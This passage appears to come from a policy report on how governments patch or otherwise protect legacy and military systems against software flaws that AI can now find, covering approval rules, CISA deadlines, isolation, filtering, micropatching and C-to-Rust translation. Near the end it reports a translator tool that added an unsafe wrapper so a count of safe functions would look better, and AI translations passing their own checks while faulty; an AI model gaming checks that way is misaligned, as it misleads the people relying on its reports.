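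Weapons may be patched faster or slower than public reports indicate, because secrecy could hide either problems or progress. For example, a classified report may describe a flaw that would disable a whole class of ship, or an emergency patch that reached every ship in a week.

That record has also become harder to find. On July 30, 2026, the Pentagon removed the links to 25 years of DOT&E's annual reports and called this a security measure, according to POGO, a watchdog group that has republished the reports. POGO also says DOT&E lost more than half its staff in 2025 and cut the number of programs it oversees from 251 to 152, though DOT&E's own list had 173 in September 2025. With fewer programs under review, some flaws may go unrecorded even in classified reports.

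China and Russia publish nothing comparable about their own weapons. If one of them were the trailing state, outsiders would have to estimate its patching speed from American programs, which may have better software tools but also answer to more reviewers.

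## Approval rules and patch records for government software

In the United States, a patch for a government computer can need three official approvals that a patch for a home computer never needs. One covers the whole system, one its encryption, and one the security features of certain products. All three work better for products that stay the same for years than for software that changes every few weeks.

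### Authorization to operate

An official who signs an authorization to operate accepts the system's current risks. A small patch normally leaves the authorization in force. For example, staff patching the message-decoding library on an air base server would record the change, judge whether it affects security, test the patch and install it. Under NIST's guidance, a new authorization decision is needed only for changes likely to affect security substantially, such as a new operating system, new hardware or different encryption.

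Legacy systems can face the longest approval process. If a server's operating system no longer gets patches, staff may have to move to a newer one, which can reopen the whole authorization.

Each agency's own officials make approval decisions, so there is no central queue. CSET's *Outpaced*, which draws partly on the experience of people who have been through the process, finds that more than a decade of reform has barely changed the first half of military software approval, the half that takes the most time when the military adopts something new. This is weak evidence about patches to already approved systems. But a trailing state with similar rules would have to get its new defensive AI approved before the AI could patch anything.

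### Validated encryption

Federal agencies must use encryption that meets the FIPS 140 standard. A vendor packages its encryption code as a module, a laboratory tests the module, and a program at NIST reviews the results and issues a certificate for that exact version. If the vendor changes the module's code, the new version has no certificate until the program accepts it.

Many patches do not change the validated cryptographic module. The Heartbleed flaw, for example, was in a part of OpenSSL outside the module, so owners could fix it without waiting for a certificate. For fixes inside the module, NIST has shorter procedures if the change does not affect security functions or if it repairs a published vulnerability. The laboratory then checks what changed instead of retesting the whole module.

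Modules seeking full validation used to wait close to two years before a review could begin, according to ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs*. In slides for an OpenSSL conference, Lawlor (2025) counted 236 modules in process in late September 2025 and seven validations in August and September. At that pace, clearing the backlog would have taken more than five years. Lawlor estimated that the program had about 15 staff.

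NIST had already tried to reduce the backlog in 2024 by offering interim certificates for modules submitted before that year, as Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue* describes. Lawlor says this did little to shorten the wait. The program then decided to review some simpler modules less exhaustively and aimed to clear the queue by mid-2026.

That seems to have worked, though a few months late. Sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) listed 295 modules in process on June 28, 2026, and a later sec-certs snapshot listed 217 on August 10. NIST's *Modules In Process List* had 183 on November 23. At least 112 modules therefore left the list in under five months, or about 23 a month, though some may have left without a certificate.

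On that November list, only 12 modules were waiting for a review to begin. Eight had waited less than four weeks. The other four, all storage drives from one manufacturer, had waited 11 to 16 months. A review cannot start until the laboratory pays a fee, so a shortage of reviewers may not have caused these long waits.

The review itself can still take months. Of the 174 modules that NIST listed by name, 71 were under review, one of them since July 30. Another 50 were waiting for their laboratories to respond to reviewers' comments. AI could help the laboratories write those responses. One vendor submitted a module on May 19 (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*), and six months later the program was still resolving comments on it.

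Laboratory testing comes before this. Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3* estimates 18 to 30 months for the whole process, which probably reflects the old queue. None of these figures shows how long a security fix waits, because NIST's list does not separate patched versions from new modules.

### Common Criteria certificates

Common Criteria is an international standard for testing the security features of products such as firewalls and operating systems. The National Security Agency (NSA) oversees the US program. Products bought for national security systems, which include many military and intelligence networks, generally must have passed this testing.

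A certificate covers one version of a product in a particular configuration. After patching the product, the maker writes an analysis of the changes. If the change is minor, as most bug fixes are, the program can extend the certificate based on that analysis. If the change significantly alters a security feature, a laboratory has to evaluate the product again. The US program expects a full evaluation to take no more than about six months, but this is a limit, not a measure of actual waits.

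The rule mainly governs purchases, so it should rarely stop staff from patching a firewall they already own. It could delay them in replacing an unsupported firewall with a new model that has no certificate yet.

### A certified flaw or an uncertified fix

Suppose the missing length check is inside the encryption module of a gateway that lets an agency's staff work from home. Version 3.1 of the module is certified, but the flaw is fixed only in version 3.2, which is not. If the agency keeps 3.1, it obeys the encryption rule, but an attacker can compare the two versions and work out how to break in. If it installs 3.2, it may break the rule. It could also turn off the gateway, but then staff couldn't work from home.

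Installing the uncertified fix is usually the better choice for a flaw like this. Adding a length check is unlikely to weaken the encryption, while the known flaw could let in anyone with an exploit. The certificate means only that version 3.1 passed the required tests, not that it has no flaws.

The choice is harder if the new version also changes how the module creates secret keys. A mistake there could let a rival read the agency's messages unnoticed for years, and an independent reviewer might be the only person likely to catch it. Vendors can partly avoid this problem by releasing the security fix separately from other changes.

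The problem is worse for some older products, whose certificates under the previous version of the standard, FIPS 140-2, expired in September 2026. Keyfactor says agencies can keep using recently validated FIPS 140-2 modules in existing systems, but Lawlor notes that laboratories can no longer submit revised versions under the old standard. If such a module has a flaw, its vendor would have to get the fixed version validated under the new standard, and may not bother for a discontinued product.

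### Deadlines for known exploited flaws

Certificates can delay a patch, but CISA's deadlines push agencies to install it. CISA started its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2021 and gave civilian agencies three weeks to address each new entry, according to The Record's *CISA*.

In 2023 Eric Goldstein, then a senior CISA official, told Congress that agencies had fixed more than 12 million cases in two years. The share of cases open for 45 days or more had fallen by 72 percent. On average, agencies fixed listed flaws nine days faster than other flaws, and 36 days faster on internet-facing machines.

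The figures suggest that agencies can move much faster when a flaw is urgent and the machine is exposed. But Goldstein described changes without giving the starting or ending levels, so a 72 percent fall could have taken the share from 50 percent to 14, or from 10 percent to 3. The 45-day mark is also more than twice the three-week deadline, so the figure does not show how often agencies patched on time.

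CISA may also have missed some exposed machines. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) reports that many agencies had blocked the internet addresses CISA uses to scan their networks. It is unclear how many were blocking them in 2023, and Goldstein said that CISA could also see flaws across 102 agencies in real time.

In June 2026 CISA replaced the three-week rule with a more selective one, *BOD 26-04* (2026). The deadline now depends on whether the machine is exposed to the public, whether the flaw is on the list, whether an attacker could automate the whole attack, and whether the attack would give partial or total control. When all four factors are at their worst, an agency has three days to fix the flaw and must check whether someone has already broken in.

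Other flaws have longer deadlines of up to 60 days, or can wait until the machine's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. For the most urgent flaws, CISA's guidance is to identify affected systems within two hours of a flaw's listing and install the patch within 24 hours, after saving evidence of any break-in.

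The law firm Wiley Rein called these deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). It pointed out that the guidance does not cover flaws without a patch, or flaws that attackers use before CISA lists them. Agencies can ask CISA for help if a patch is very difficult to install, which might include a gateway whose patched encryption module will not be certified within three days.

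Agencies have until December 7, 2026, to adopt the new deadlines, so there are no compliance results yet. CISA was already setting very short deadlines in the autumn. In late October, after attackers began exploiting critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used on many websites, CISA gave agencies until October 29 to fix them (Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026)).

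The new rule gives agencies a reason to use compensating controls, because taking a machine off the internet can extend the deadline for patching it. But the rule may leave minor flaws in old systems for years if nobody schedules an upgrade. Lieutenant General Stanton has warned that attackers can use AI to chain minor flaws together, which would make leaving them unpatched riskier than it used to be.

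CISA's directives do not apply to national security systems or to certain systems that the Pentagon and intelligence agencies run, so the compliance figures leave out many of the networks a rival would most want to attack.

### Equipment that no patch can fix

In February 2026 CISA ordered civilian agencies to remove unsupported edge devices, such as routers and firewalls whose makers no longer issue security updates. Agencies had to report these devices by May 5, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable Edge Devices*. They have 12 months from the order to remove devices that were already unsupported and 18 months to replace all the devices they identified, according to Particle.news' *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Replace Unsupported Edge Devices*. The first removal deadline is in February 2027, so it is too early to judge the results.

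Those 12 to 18 months apply to ordinary network equipment that agencies can buy from a catalog. Agencies can remove it much faster in an emergency. When attackers were exploiting flaws in Cisco firewalls in 2025, CISA's *ED 25-03* required agencies to find every affected model, disconnect the unsupported ones and upgrade those they kept. Disconnecting a firewall can end the danger the same day, but the agency still needs a replacement or another way to connect.

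Large old systems are much harder to disconnect. For GAO's *Information Technology* (2025), auditors asked 24 agencies to each name the three old systems most in need of replacement, then picked the worst 11 of the 69 named. Seven were running with known vulnerabilities, and four had unsupported hardware or software.

One of them, a 51-year-old system at the Environmental Protection Agency, has vulnerabilities that the agency can fix only by modernizing it. The agency planned to finish modernizing it in December 2028, more than three years after the audit. GAO also found a 60-year-old Defense Department system with no documented modernization plan, although officials said modernization was already under way.

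GAO chose the worst cases, so they do not represent a typical federal system, and some of the vulnerabilities may be hard for an outsider to reach. The audit is better evidence of slow replacement. By February 2025, agencies had finished modernizing three of the ten systems that GAO singled out in 2019.

Money is part of the problem. Agencies spend more than $100 billion a year on IT, and typically about 80 percent of that goes to running and maintaining existing systems. By June 2025, the government's modernization fund had put about $1.03 billion into 68 projects (GAO, *Technology Modernization Fund*, 2026), an average of about $15 million each.

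Agencies may also not know all the systems they own. A bill introduced in the House in April 2026 would make each agency list its legacy systems and write a five-year plan for them, according to CGI's *Modernizing federal enterprise* (2026). AI could help compile these lists and translate old code. AI might be especially useful for the Treasury's two systems on GAO's list, which run partly on COBOL, a language fewer and fewer programmers know.

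### What officials have said about military networks

CISA's figures don't cover most military networks, where the public evidence is mainly what officials choose to disclose in talks. Several officials spoke at a defense intelligence conference in Tampa, which Breaking Defense covered in *Why patching networks against cyberattacks is ‘very scary’*.

Roger Greenwell is chief information officer of the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's network. He said vendors were finding flaws in their own code and releasing patches at a rate the agency had never seen, and that his staff were working very hard to keep up. The agency also couldn't accept the downtime that patches require. He wanted backup arrangements and products that can be patched while still running.

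Colin Hankey, an official at the State Department, said his staff no longer had time to work out exactly what each patch would do, so they accepted more risk than before. That meant skipping some of the testing that slows patches down. An example from the Defense Intelligence Agency shows the risk. One of its tools found a zero-day in a company's product, and the company released a patch several weeks later. A second scan showed that the patch did not work, so the agency had to go back to the company.

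Elizabeth Durham-Ruiz of Strategic Command, which controls US nuclear forces, said that when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, officials first thought they would stop patching. They decided that this was untenable and set up a team to review every authorized interruption of service.

A government that feared an attack might not patch faster. Owners of ordinary servers rushed to patch when worms were spreading, but they could tolerate a short outage, whereas Strategic Command's officials worried that a system would be down when they needed it. The United States was not under attack, and a state that knew its rival held exploits might decide differently. But its commanders would face the same conflict between keeping systems running and fixing them, and both would matter more.

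According to Harper, in September 2026 Stanton blamed the Pentagon's three decades of deferred maintenance on its failure to treat the network as a weapon system that needs upkeep like a tank or a ship. Stanton also said the number of zero-days had grown tenfold.

Stanton did not explain what he was counting or over what period. Google's count of zero-days used in attacks shows no such rise between 2023 and 2025. He may have meant flaws that AI tools discovered in 2026, which would fit the Glasswing figures better.

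The officials gave no patching times or counts of unpatched machines, and people who run networks have reasons to stress how hard the job is, especially if they want money or better products. Still, several organizations described the same conflict between patching and staying online, so one badly run office is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Attempts to speed up approval

The Pentagon has tried to replace some one-time inspections with continuous authorization, in which an official approves the way a team builds, tests and monitors its software. The team can then release updates without a new decision each time, as long as the monitoring shows that the risk stays acceptable. The message-library patch could go out as soon as it passed the team's automated tests.

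This works best for modern software on a connected network. If a radar console sends no monitoring data for weeks, the official has little information to base a decision on, and a legacy system may have no automated tests.

In September 2025 the Pentagon extended the idea to its whole approval process. Its new Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which replaced the old framework, has five phases and ten principles, including automation and continuous monitoring, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct*. Another principle is reciprocity, meaning one office accepts another's security review instead of repeating it. That could save a lot of time when many bases use the same software.

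The new process makes some allowance for systems that are hard to monitor. According to the Pentagon's chart, *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, the team that defends a network can partially take on a system, with isolation, new sensors and an additional risk review. This may be the realistic option for much old equipment, although it requires people to install the sensors.

A separate effort, the Software Fast Track, began in 2025. It aims to replace some of the paperwork with evidence from vendors, such as a list of a product's components, and to check that evidence with automated tools. A component list would also help staff find every copy of a flawed library, which was the main difficulty with Log4Shell.

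Official descriptions of these reforms give their goals but do not compare approval times before and after, so there is no good basis for estimating the time saved. NIST's shorter queue of encryption modules awaiting review is better evidence that reform can work. NIST shortened the queue partly by reviewing some modules less thoroughly, and other approving officials could do the same for low-risk changes.

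President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, gave the Pentagon and the committee that sets rules for national security systems 30 days to prioritize cyber defense. It also ordered several agencies to form a clearinghouse that would find and confirm flaws, decide which to fix first and help distribute patches. But the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), does not mention authorizations to operate or certificates. If a patch reaches an agency sooner but still has to wait for the same approval, it may not be installed much sooner.

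The order also provided no new money. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury, which leads the clearinghouse, had not specifically requested funds for it. It also warns that gathering sensitive cyber data in federal systems could attract attackers. A list of flaws that the government had confirmed but not yet fixed would be very useful to a rival planning an attack.

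### Which delays an order could remove

In an emergency, a government could suspend its own approval rules in a day, but it could not create a spare server or a patch for a discontinued product that quickly.

| Cause of delay | What an order could do immediately | What the government would risk |
|---|---|---|
| An official has to sign | Allow the patch and review it afterwards | Harm to connected systems |
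| The fix has no certificate | Allow the uncertified version | A mistake in the encryption that nobody notices |
| Staff have to test it | Shorten the tests or install it in stages | An outage caused by a faulty patch |
| The system cannot stop | Restart it now | Losing the service at a critical moment |
| No patch exists | Disconnect the machine | Losing whatever the machine does |

Suppose a patch for a military supply server waits 30 days for a signature, 180 for an encryption certificate, 5 for testing and 10 for a night when the server can restart, for a total of 225 days. If the government waived the certificate and an official signed the same day, the patch would be installed after 15 days. A second server that could take over during the restart would remove most of the remaining wait, but someone would have had to buy and configure it beforehand.

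These proportions are invented and could be very different in practice. If the patch did not touch the encryption module and the authorization stayed in force, the same server would wait only 15 days even under the rules, and an order to suspend them would save nothing. Goldstein's figures do not divide the time agencies took into approval, testing and waiting for an outage, so they do not show what the real proportions are.

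A trailing state could prepare for this in peacetime by deciding which approvals to suspend in a crisis and who may restart each system. Strategic Command had to work out its procedure after the war in Ukraine had begun. With the rules settled in advance, commanders could spend the first days of a crisis on the harder question of which systems they can risk stopping.

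## Trials of protection that does not wait for a patch

An attacker can use a flaw only by getting data to it, and gains little if the compromised machine gives access to nothing useful. A state could therefore leave the valve controller unpatched and instead cut the connection that carries the overlong message, block the message before it arrives, or confine an attacker who gets in. This is the strongest reply to the argument that slow patching would keep a trailing state exposed, because some of these protections take minutes to install. Others change the software itself and can take as long as a patch or longer.

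### Disconnecting equipment

Engineers can unplug the cable between a plant and its office network in a minute, without the vendor's help. After that, the overlong message can come only from inside the plant. If office staff still need readings, engineers can fit a data diode, a device that sends data out and physically cannot carry any back in.

Finding out what depends on a network cable takes longer than unplugging it. A disconnected plant may lose its vendor's remote support or the alarm that wakes an engineer at night. A utility that runs 400 substations from one control room would have to send people to operate them by hand, and it may not have enough staff. AI could read months of network logs and list every connection in use, so staff would know beforehand what they would lose. Isolation also slows later patches, because someone has to carry each one to the site.

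Few public trials have tested isolated plants against skilled attackers, and Faghani's simulation used a synthetic network. In the best-known real case, isolation failed to keep out the Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010. It reached an Iranian uranium enrichment plant that had no internet connection, probably on USB sticks, and *ICSPatch* describes how it then altered the programs on Siemens controllers. But isolation did force the attackers to get their code carried into the building, which would be hard to do at many plants at once.

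### Filtering dangerous traffic

Where a connection has to stay up, a filter can inspect its traffic. TXOne's *Edge Virtual Patching for Manufacturing Assets* (2025) describes a device that sits in front of an unpatched controller, blocks known exploits and lets approved commands through. Vendors call this virtual patching. For the flaw in the message library, the filter needs one simple rule that drops any message longer than the controller can hold.

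The plant has to buy the box and briefly interrupt the connection to install it. After that, adding a rule can take minutes and doesn't change the controller's software. Engineers still have to check that the rule never blocks a message the plant needs, such as an emergency shutdown command.

AI can speed up the writing of these rules. In August 2026, Palo Alto Networks announced a service that uses AI to find flaws and filters attacks on them before the flaws become public (*Harnessing AI for Prevention*). The company contrasts this with an industry average of 55 days to install a patch. A trailing state could use the same approach to block attacks on hundreds of newly found flaws while its engineers worked through the patches. It would need to keep the rules secret, because an attacker who saw a rule blocking overlong messages would know to try them on machines without a filter.

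Palo Alto Networks sells the service, and the available test results for filters are less encouraging. BetaNews' *Organizations only prevent six out of 10 cyberattacks* reports on more than 14 million attacks that Picus Security simulated against its customers' defenses, including firewalls and intrusion prevention systems. The defenses stopped about 60 percent of attacks overall, 73 percent of malware downloads and 18 percent of attempts to steal data. If each attack independently had a 60 percent chance of being stopped, an attacker who tried five would get at least one through 92 percent of the time (1 − 0.6^5).

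That calculation is probably too pessimistic for a filter built around one known flaw, because the Picus attacks were of many kinds and were run against whatever defenses the customers already had. A rule on message length could stop every overlong message the filter can read, but it would miss those inside encrypted traffic and those sent from a technician's laptop plugged in behind the filter. It would also miss an intruder who uses an approved workstation to send the normal command to open the valve.

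### Repairing programs without their source code

Isolation and filtering leave the flaw in place. For a legacy system whose source code is missing, the alternative is to edit the compiled software, the machine code that the computer runs. When it launched its Assured Micropatching program, DARPA (2019) described how engineers did this. They worked out the software's structure, wrote the patch by hand and tested it, with little assurance that the rest of the software would keep working.

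The program funded tools to find the flawed part of compiled software, change as little of the code as possible, and prove what the change does. According to its developer in Draper's *How to Deal with Legacy Software Vulnerabilities*, one of these tools, VIBES, proves that a patch makes only the intended change and produces evidence for recertification. A smaller change should give testers less to check. DARPA's *Assured MicroPatching (AMP) Program* (2025) states that such proofs cut the time to test and deploy a patched system from months to days.

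DARPA does not say which systems it timed or who approved the patches, so it is unclear whether that figure holds for weapons in service. If it did, it would weaken the case for slow patching more than any faster bug finder could. *Assured Micropatching Hackathon* (Shortridge, 2023) reports that, in one demonstration at a Colorado State University laboratory, researchers used a micropatch to stop attempts to exploit a flaw in an engine's software. This shows that a micropatch can protect real machinery, but not whether a safety authority would accept the proof in place of months of tests.

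*SCRIBE* (Dai, Priyadarshan and colleagues, 2026) gives better numbers for how easily people and AI can write such patches. The paper's tool turns one function of a compiled program back into readable C code. Someone adds the missing length check, and the tool compiles the function and fits it back into the original program. The difficult part is keeping every variable at the location the rest of the program uses for it. Reconstructed code often loses these locations, so the tool recovers them from the original machine code.

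With the tool, 18 volunteers of varying experience repaired every flaw they were given, compared with a 3.7 percent success rate without it. Three language models from 2025 went from no successes to 100 percent when they used the tool. It handled 13 of 14 real flaws, all in common command-line and programming utilities. These programs don't have to respond by a deadline or control equipment such as valves, so the results are more informative about writing a patch than about whether a plant could trust it.

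When a flaw is in a shared library that its maintainers have already fixed, a device's owner can compile the fixed version, compare it with the old copy in the device, and transplant only the instructions that differ. *Match & Mend* (Jänich, Sievers and Kinder, 2025) describes a tool that automates this for the kind of processor common in cheap connected devices. The tool patched 76 percent of the targeted flaws in a standard benchmark and 96 percent of those in 30 real firmware images (copies of the software built into devices).

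Someone still has to copy the firmware off the device and install the repaired version, and some devices accept only files their maker has digitally signed. The owner also has to test the repair and usually restart the machine. Repair without source code therefore helps most with machines that would otherwise never get a patch.

### Updating a system while it runs

Hotpatching changes a program without restarting it. *ICSPatch*, which hotpatches plant controllers, copies a test controller's memory, replays an attack in simulation to find the flawed step, and writes a small check into the live controller's memory. The researchers wrote 24 vulnerable programs covering five industries, and in trials ICSPatch located and patched the flaws in all of them. It also worked on a real controller connected to a simulated desalination plant, with negligible delay.

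The method needs administrator access to the controller and an example input that triggers the flaw. It cannot guarantee that the patch is correct, so process engineers have to check it on a test controller first. An attacker who can rewrite the control program can also remove the patch.

Cars have a similar problem, because a software change to the brakes can require months of revalidation. In *Patchlings*, Liu, Kulandaivel and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce that work by limiting what a patch can affect. The manufacturer leaves placeholders in the original firmware for later patches. Each patch runs only for specified tasks, and each task includes some spare time. If the spare time is 50 microseconds and a patch needs 20, the task still finishes at the same time as before. Engineers can then concentrate on the tasks that changed instead of retesting the whole vehicle.

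On an automotive test board, the system ran its checks in less than 4 microseconds with a patch installed, and it made the firmware 6 to 7 percent larger. Liu and colleagues, some of whom work for the car parts maker Bosch, designed it to fit the strictest automotive safety rules but have not had it certified. They expect the approach to work in aircraft and industrial controllers too.

A 15-year-old valve controller has no placeholders. Adding them would take a full firmware update, with the testing and downtime that hotpatching is supposed to avoid. A trailing state should require placeholders in its next generation of equipment, but hotpatching would do little for the machines already installed.

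### The helicopter that hackers could not take over

In 2013, professional hackers hired by DARPA broke into the computers of the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. They could have crashed it or sent it anywhere. In February 2017, the same type of helicopter flew near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot aboard, while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, written by engineers who worked on the project, reports that the attack compromised some subsystems but did not affect the flight.

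Between those dates, DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS) had rebuilt the mission computer around seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. seL4's developers had proved mathematically that its roughly 10,000 lines of C code behave as specified, and that a program cannot change another program's data without permission.

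The engineers moved the old software onto seL4 in stages. They first ran all of it inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer. This added no security by itself but let them split the software into separate compartments with limited connections between them. They then rewrote the most important parts, such as the code that checks commands from the ground, in a safer language. They left the camera software unchanged in its own compartment. Boeing's engineers, who were not specialists in proofs, did most of this work.

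According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the hackers had six weeks to break the new version and failed. They then received full control of the camera's compartment, along with all the code and documentation, and still could not break out of it. This was a much harder test than most in GAO's review of weapons.

DARPA says the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to remain stuck, but the engineers' account is more cautious. The proofs cover the kernel and parts of its setup, while the argument that the whole helicopter is secure still relies on informal reasoning to extend them. The design did not address radio jamming. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes an attack model that could threaten drones protected this way.

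Containment protects everything except the part the attacker has taken over. If a warship's radar software were isolated from its other systems, the overlong message could no longer give an attacker control of the weapons, but it could still blank the radar. The method works best when the vulnerable part is something the crew can do without, like a camera.

Rebuilding software this way also takes years. On the small quadcopter that DARPA used as a first test, the team rewrote about 80,000 of 100,000 lines of code. Part of the time between 2013 and 2017 went into inventing the tools, so a second aircraft should take less time. DARPA has since applied the tools to satellites and self-driving trucks. But in 2025 Collins Aerospace had completed only an initial integration of seL4 into its software for autonomous aircraft (Collins Aerospace, 2025). A weapon rebuilt this way would also need new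 flight tests and approvals, as after any other major change.

AI has greatly reduced the effort needed to prove software correct. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system kernel of 6,657 lines that was not designed for verification. The work took 102 days, including developing the method, and produced about 1.6 million lines of proof. The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, though the comparison is rough because the two proofs cover different properties.

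The agents needed a lot of direction, with instructions about three times as long as the paper. The project found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it. The proof shows that the kernel never does certain wrong things. It does not show that programs keep making progress, which a radar crew would care about, or that one program cannot spy on another. The work took 102 days for 6,657 lines. At that rate, verifying a million lines would take about 42 years of continuous work, so for now a state would have to choose small, critical pieces to verify, as HACMS did.

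### Translating old code into safer languages

The missing length check is a memory-safety flaw, an error that lets a program access memory it shouldn't. Such flaws account for roughly 70 percent of reported vulnerabilities in critical software such as Chrome and Windows, according to *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026). Most of them exist because C and C++ let programmers make the mistake. Rust, a newer language, catches many of these errors when the program is compiled and others when it runs.

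Wallach cites an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines of code by hand would cost $1 trillion. He manages TRACTOR, a DARPA program that aims to translate C into Rust automatically. Six teams started work in June 2025, and in early 2026 he thought it was too soon to say which was ahead.

AI has already reduced the cost of a first translation. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) translated six programs of 6,000 to 23,000 lines. Each took 28 to 90 hours and cost $460 to $1,780, or at most about 30 cents a line. A person had to step in 1 to 11 times per program, for about five minutes each time. The team also put 20 old vulnerabilities back into one program before translating it, and the memory-safety flaws among them were absent from the Rust version.

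The translations passed every test the AI had been given, but only 62 to 92 percent of the tests it had never seen. Most also ran 1.28 to 1.51 times slower than the originals. If a controller has 10 milliseconds for each cycle and its C program uses 8, even the smaller slowdown would make the controller miss its deadline.

*Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) checked the released output of 11 AI translators and found faulty code from all of them. It found 160 defects, 93 of which gave wrong results or crashed on ordinary inputs. The translators' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations, nearly always because they never compared the C and Rust programs on an input that would expose the error. In one case, a C function added a chosen number of characters to a message, but its Rust version ignored that number and added them all.

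Wang and colleagues note that the output of older, rule-based translation tools usually keeps the low-level structure of the C code and offers limited safety. *Translator vs. Challenger* (2026) describes a hybrid called C2SaferRust, which starts from such a translation and has AI rewrite the unsafe parts step by step, testing that the program still behaves the same. Hassnain examined four programs that C2SaferRust had translated and found nine defects in three of them, all from AI rewrites that had passed those tests. *SafeTrans* (Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues, 2026) found that even good AI translations can keep some kinds of vulnerability.

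Owners can translate one library at a time, but a Rust library that must work inside an old C program needs some unsafe code where the two meet. Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues (2026), in *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators*, describe a case in which a team's tool produced a safe version of a function, then added an unsafe wrapper that did the whole job without calling the safe version. A count of safe functions would have made that translation look better than it was.

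A correct translation can still stop working under attack. When a Rust program catches an overlong message, it may shut down instead of letting the attacker take control. That is a big improvement for an office server, which can restart. But a shutdown may be enough for an attacker who wants to stop a radar or a water pump. Wallach mentions a Rust program that halted on an unexpected value, which led to an outage at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025.

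### Replacing the equipment

New hardware can remove an old flaw and protect against others of the same kind. Some recent Apple computers and phones have memory tagging, which labels each block of memory and halts a program that tries to access the wrong one. Wallach points out that this does not protect legacy computers. To get this protection, a state would have to buy and test new ones.

CISA gave agencies at least a year to replace even routers, and replacing a warship's radar would take far longer. AI can help design the replacement and record what the old machine did, but a factory still has to build the new one and a crew has to remove the old one.

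| Protection | What AI speeds up | What remains slow |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnection | Mapping connections | Replacing lost functions with manual work |
| Filtering | Finding flaws and writing rules | Buying, fitting and checking filters |
| Repair without source code | Writing the patch | Tests, approval and usually a restart |
| Hotpatching | Writing the patch | Tests and approval; new firmware for many old devices |
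| Verified software | Writing proofs | Redesign, system tests and certification |
| Translation into Rust | Writing the new code | Tests, approval and a restart |
| Replacement | Design work | Manufacturing, installation and certification |

### Can AI shorten the tests?

Testing slows down most of the protections in the table, so faster tests could matter more than faster patches. In one promising method, the owner runs the old and new programs on the same inputs and compares what they do, which works even if nobody remembers how the old system was designed. For the message library, the two versions should give different results only for overlong messages. AI can write and run many thousands of these regression tests overnight.

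Hassnain used this method and planted bugs to measure how many the tests would catch. They caught between 20 and 91 percent, depending on which translator's output he was checking. In the worst case, most of the missed bugs were in code that his inputs never ran. He generated the inputs with fixed scripts, and AI that read the code might reach more of it. With a range this wide, a clean result means little until someone has measured what the tests can catch.

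Comparing outputs also misses faults in timing and hardware. A simulated copy of the plant can catch some of these, as in the desalination trial, and can test conditions too dangerous to create on purpose. An accurate simulation can also run a month of operation in hours. AI can help build the simulation, but engineers must check it against the real plant, and approval can be slow, as with the F-35's simulator.

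In an invented example, testing a controller patch takes 90 days: 50 to write and run software tests, 10 on a bench with real hardware, and 30 in trial operation on a spare machine. If AI cut the software tests to 2 days, the total would fall to 42. An accurate simulation might also replace most of the trial operation, leaving about two weeks. The largest total savings therefore depend on whether an approving official accepts the simulation.

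In *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, conclude that patch deployment is harder to speed up than many steps in an attack, because it requires coordination and care to avoid unintended damage. They also expect that better modeling, testing and system design could favor defenders in the longer term. The trials are consistent with both judgments, since AI is already good at producing patches, translations and proofs, but few trials show an owner using them to protect a critical machine sooner.

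### Ukraine in early 2022

Ukraine shows how much a state can protect in weeks without fixing its old software. Ukrainian law kept government data out of the public cloud until parliament changed it on February 17, 2022, a week before Russia's full-scale invasion. Within ten weeks, officials had moved many of the central government's most important systems and records to data centers abroad, according to Microsoft, which provided some of the hosting. Amazon sent rugged storage devices that staff could fill with data and carry out of the country.

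Ukraine's move to the cloud protected its records from missiles as well as hackers. Russia hit a government data center with a cruise missile early in the war. The cloud companies also took over patching the underlying machines, although Ukrainian staff still had to maintain their own programs.

Outside help shortened other delays. A team from US Cyber Command arrived in December 2021 and searched Ukrainian networks for intruders. Hours before the invasion, Microsoft found new malware designed to destroy data on Ukrainian computers. Microsoft says it updated its antivirus software to detect the malware within three hours, and using the update did not require restarting a power plant.

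These weeks followed years of preparation. Russian hackers had cut power in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, and the NotPetya malware had wiped computers across the country in 2017. By 2022, Ukrainian engineers had practice restoring systems and operating equipment by hand, and had working relationships with foreign security companies. In April 2022, they and the security company ESET stopped an attack on high-voltage substations. A state that began preparing only when its rival's AI became dangerous would lack much of this experience.

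Equipment with a physical job could not move to the cloud. About an hour before the invasion, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that connected customers in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe to a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat. They had entered through a badly configured VPN and sent ordinary management commands that overwrote the modems' memory. Around 5,800 wind turbines in Germany lost remote monitoring. Viasat shipped about 30,000 replacement modems, which then had to be installed. Ukraine restored some communications sooner by switching to Starlink, a different satellite network, whose first terminals arrived within days.

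Ukraine's power grid also remained exposed. Mandiant later reported that Russian hackers caused a blackout in October 2022 by opening circuit breakers at a substation. They did this through the normal functions of control software that its maker no longer supported.

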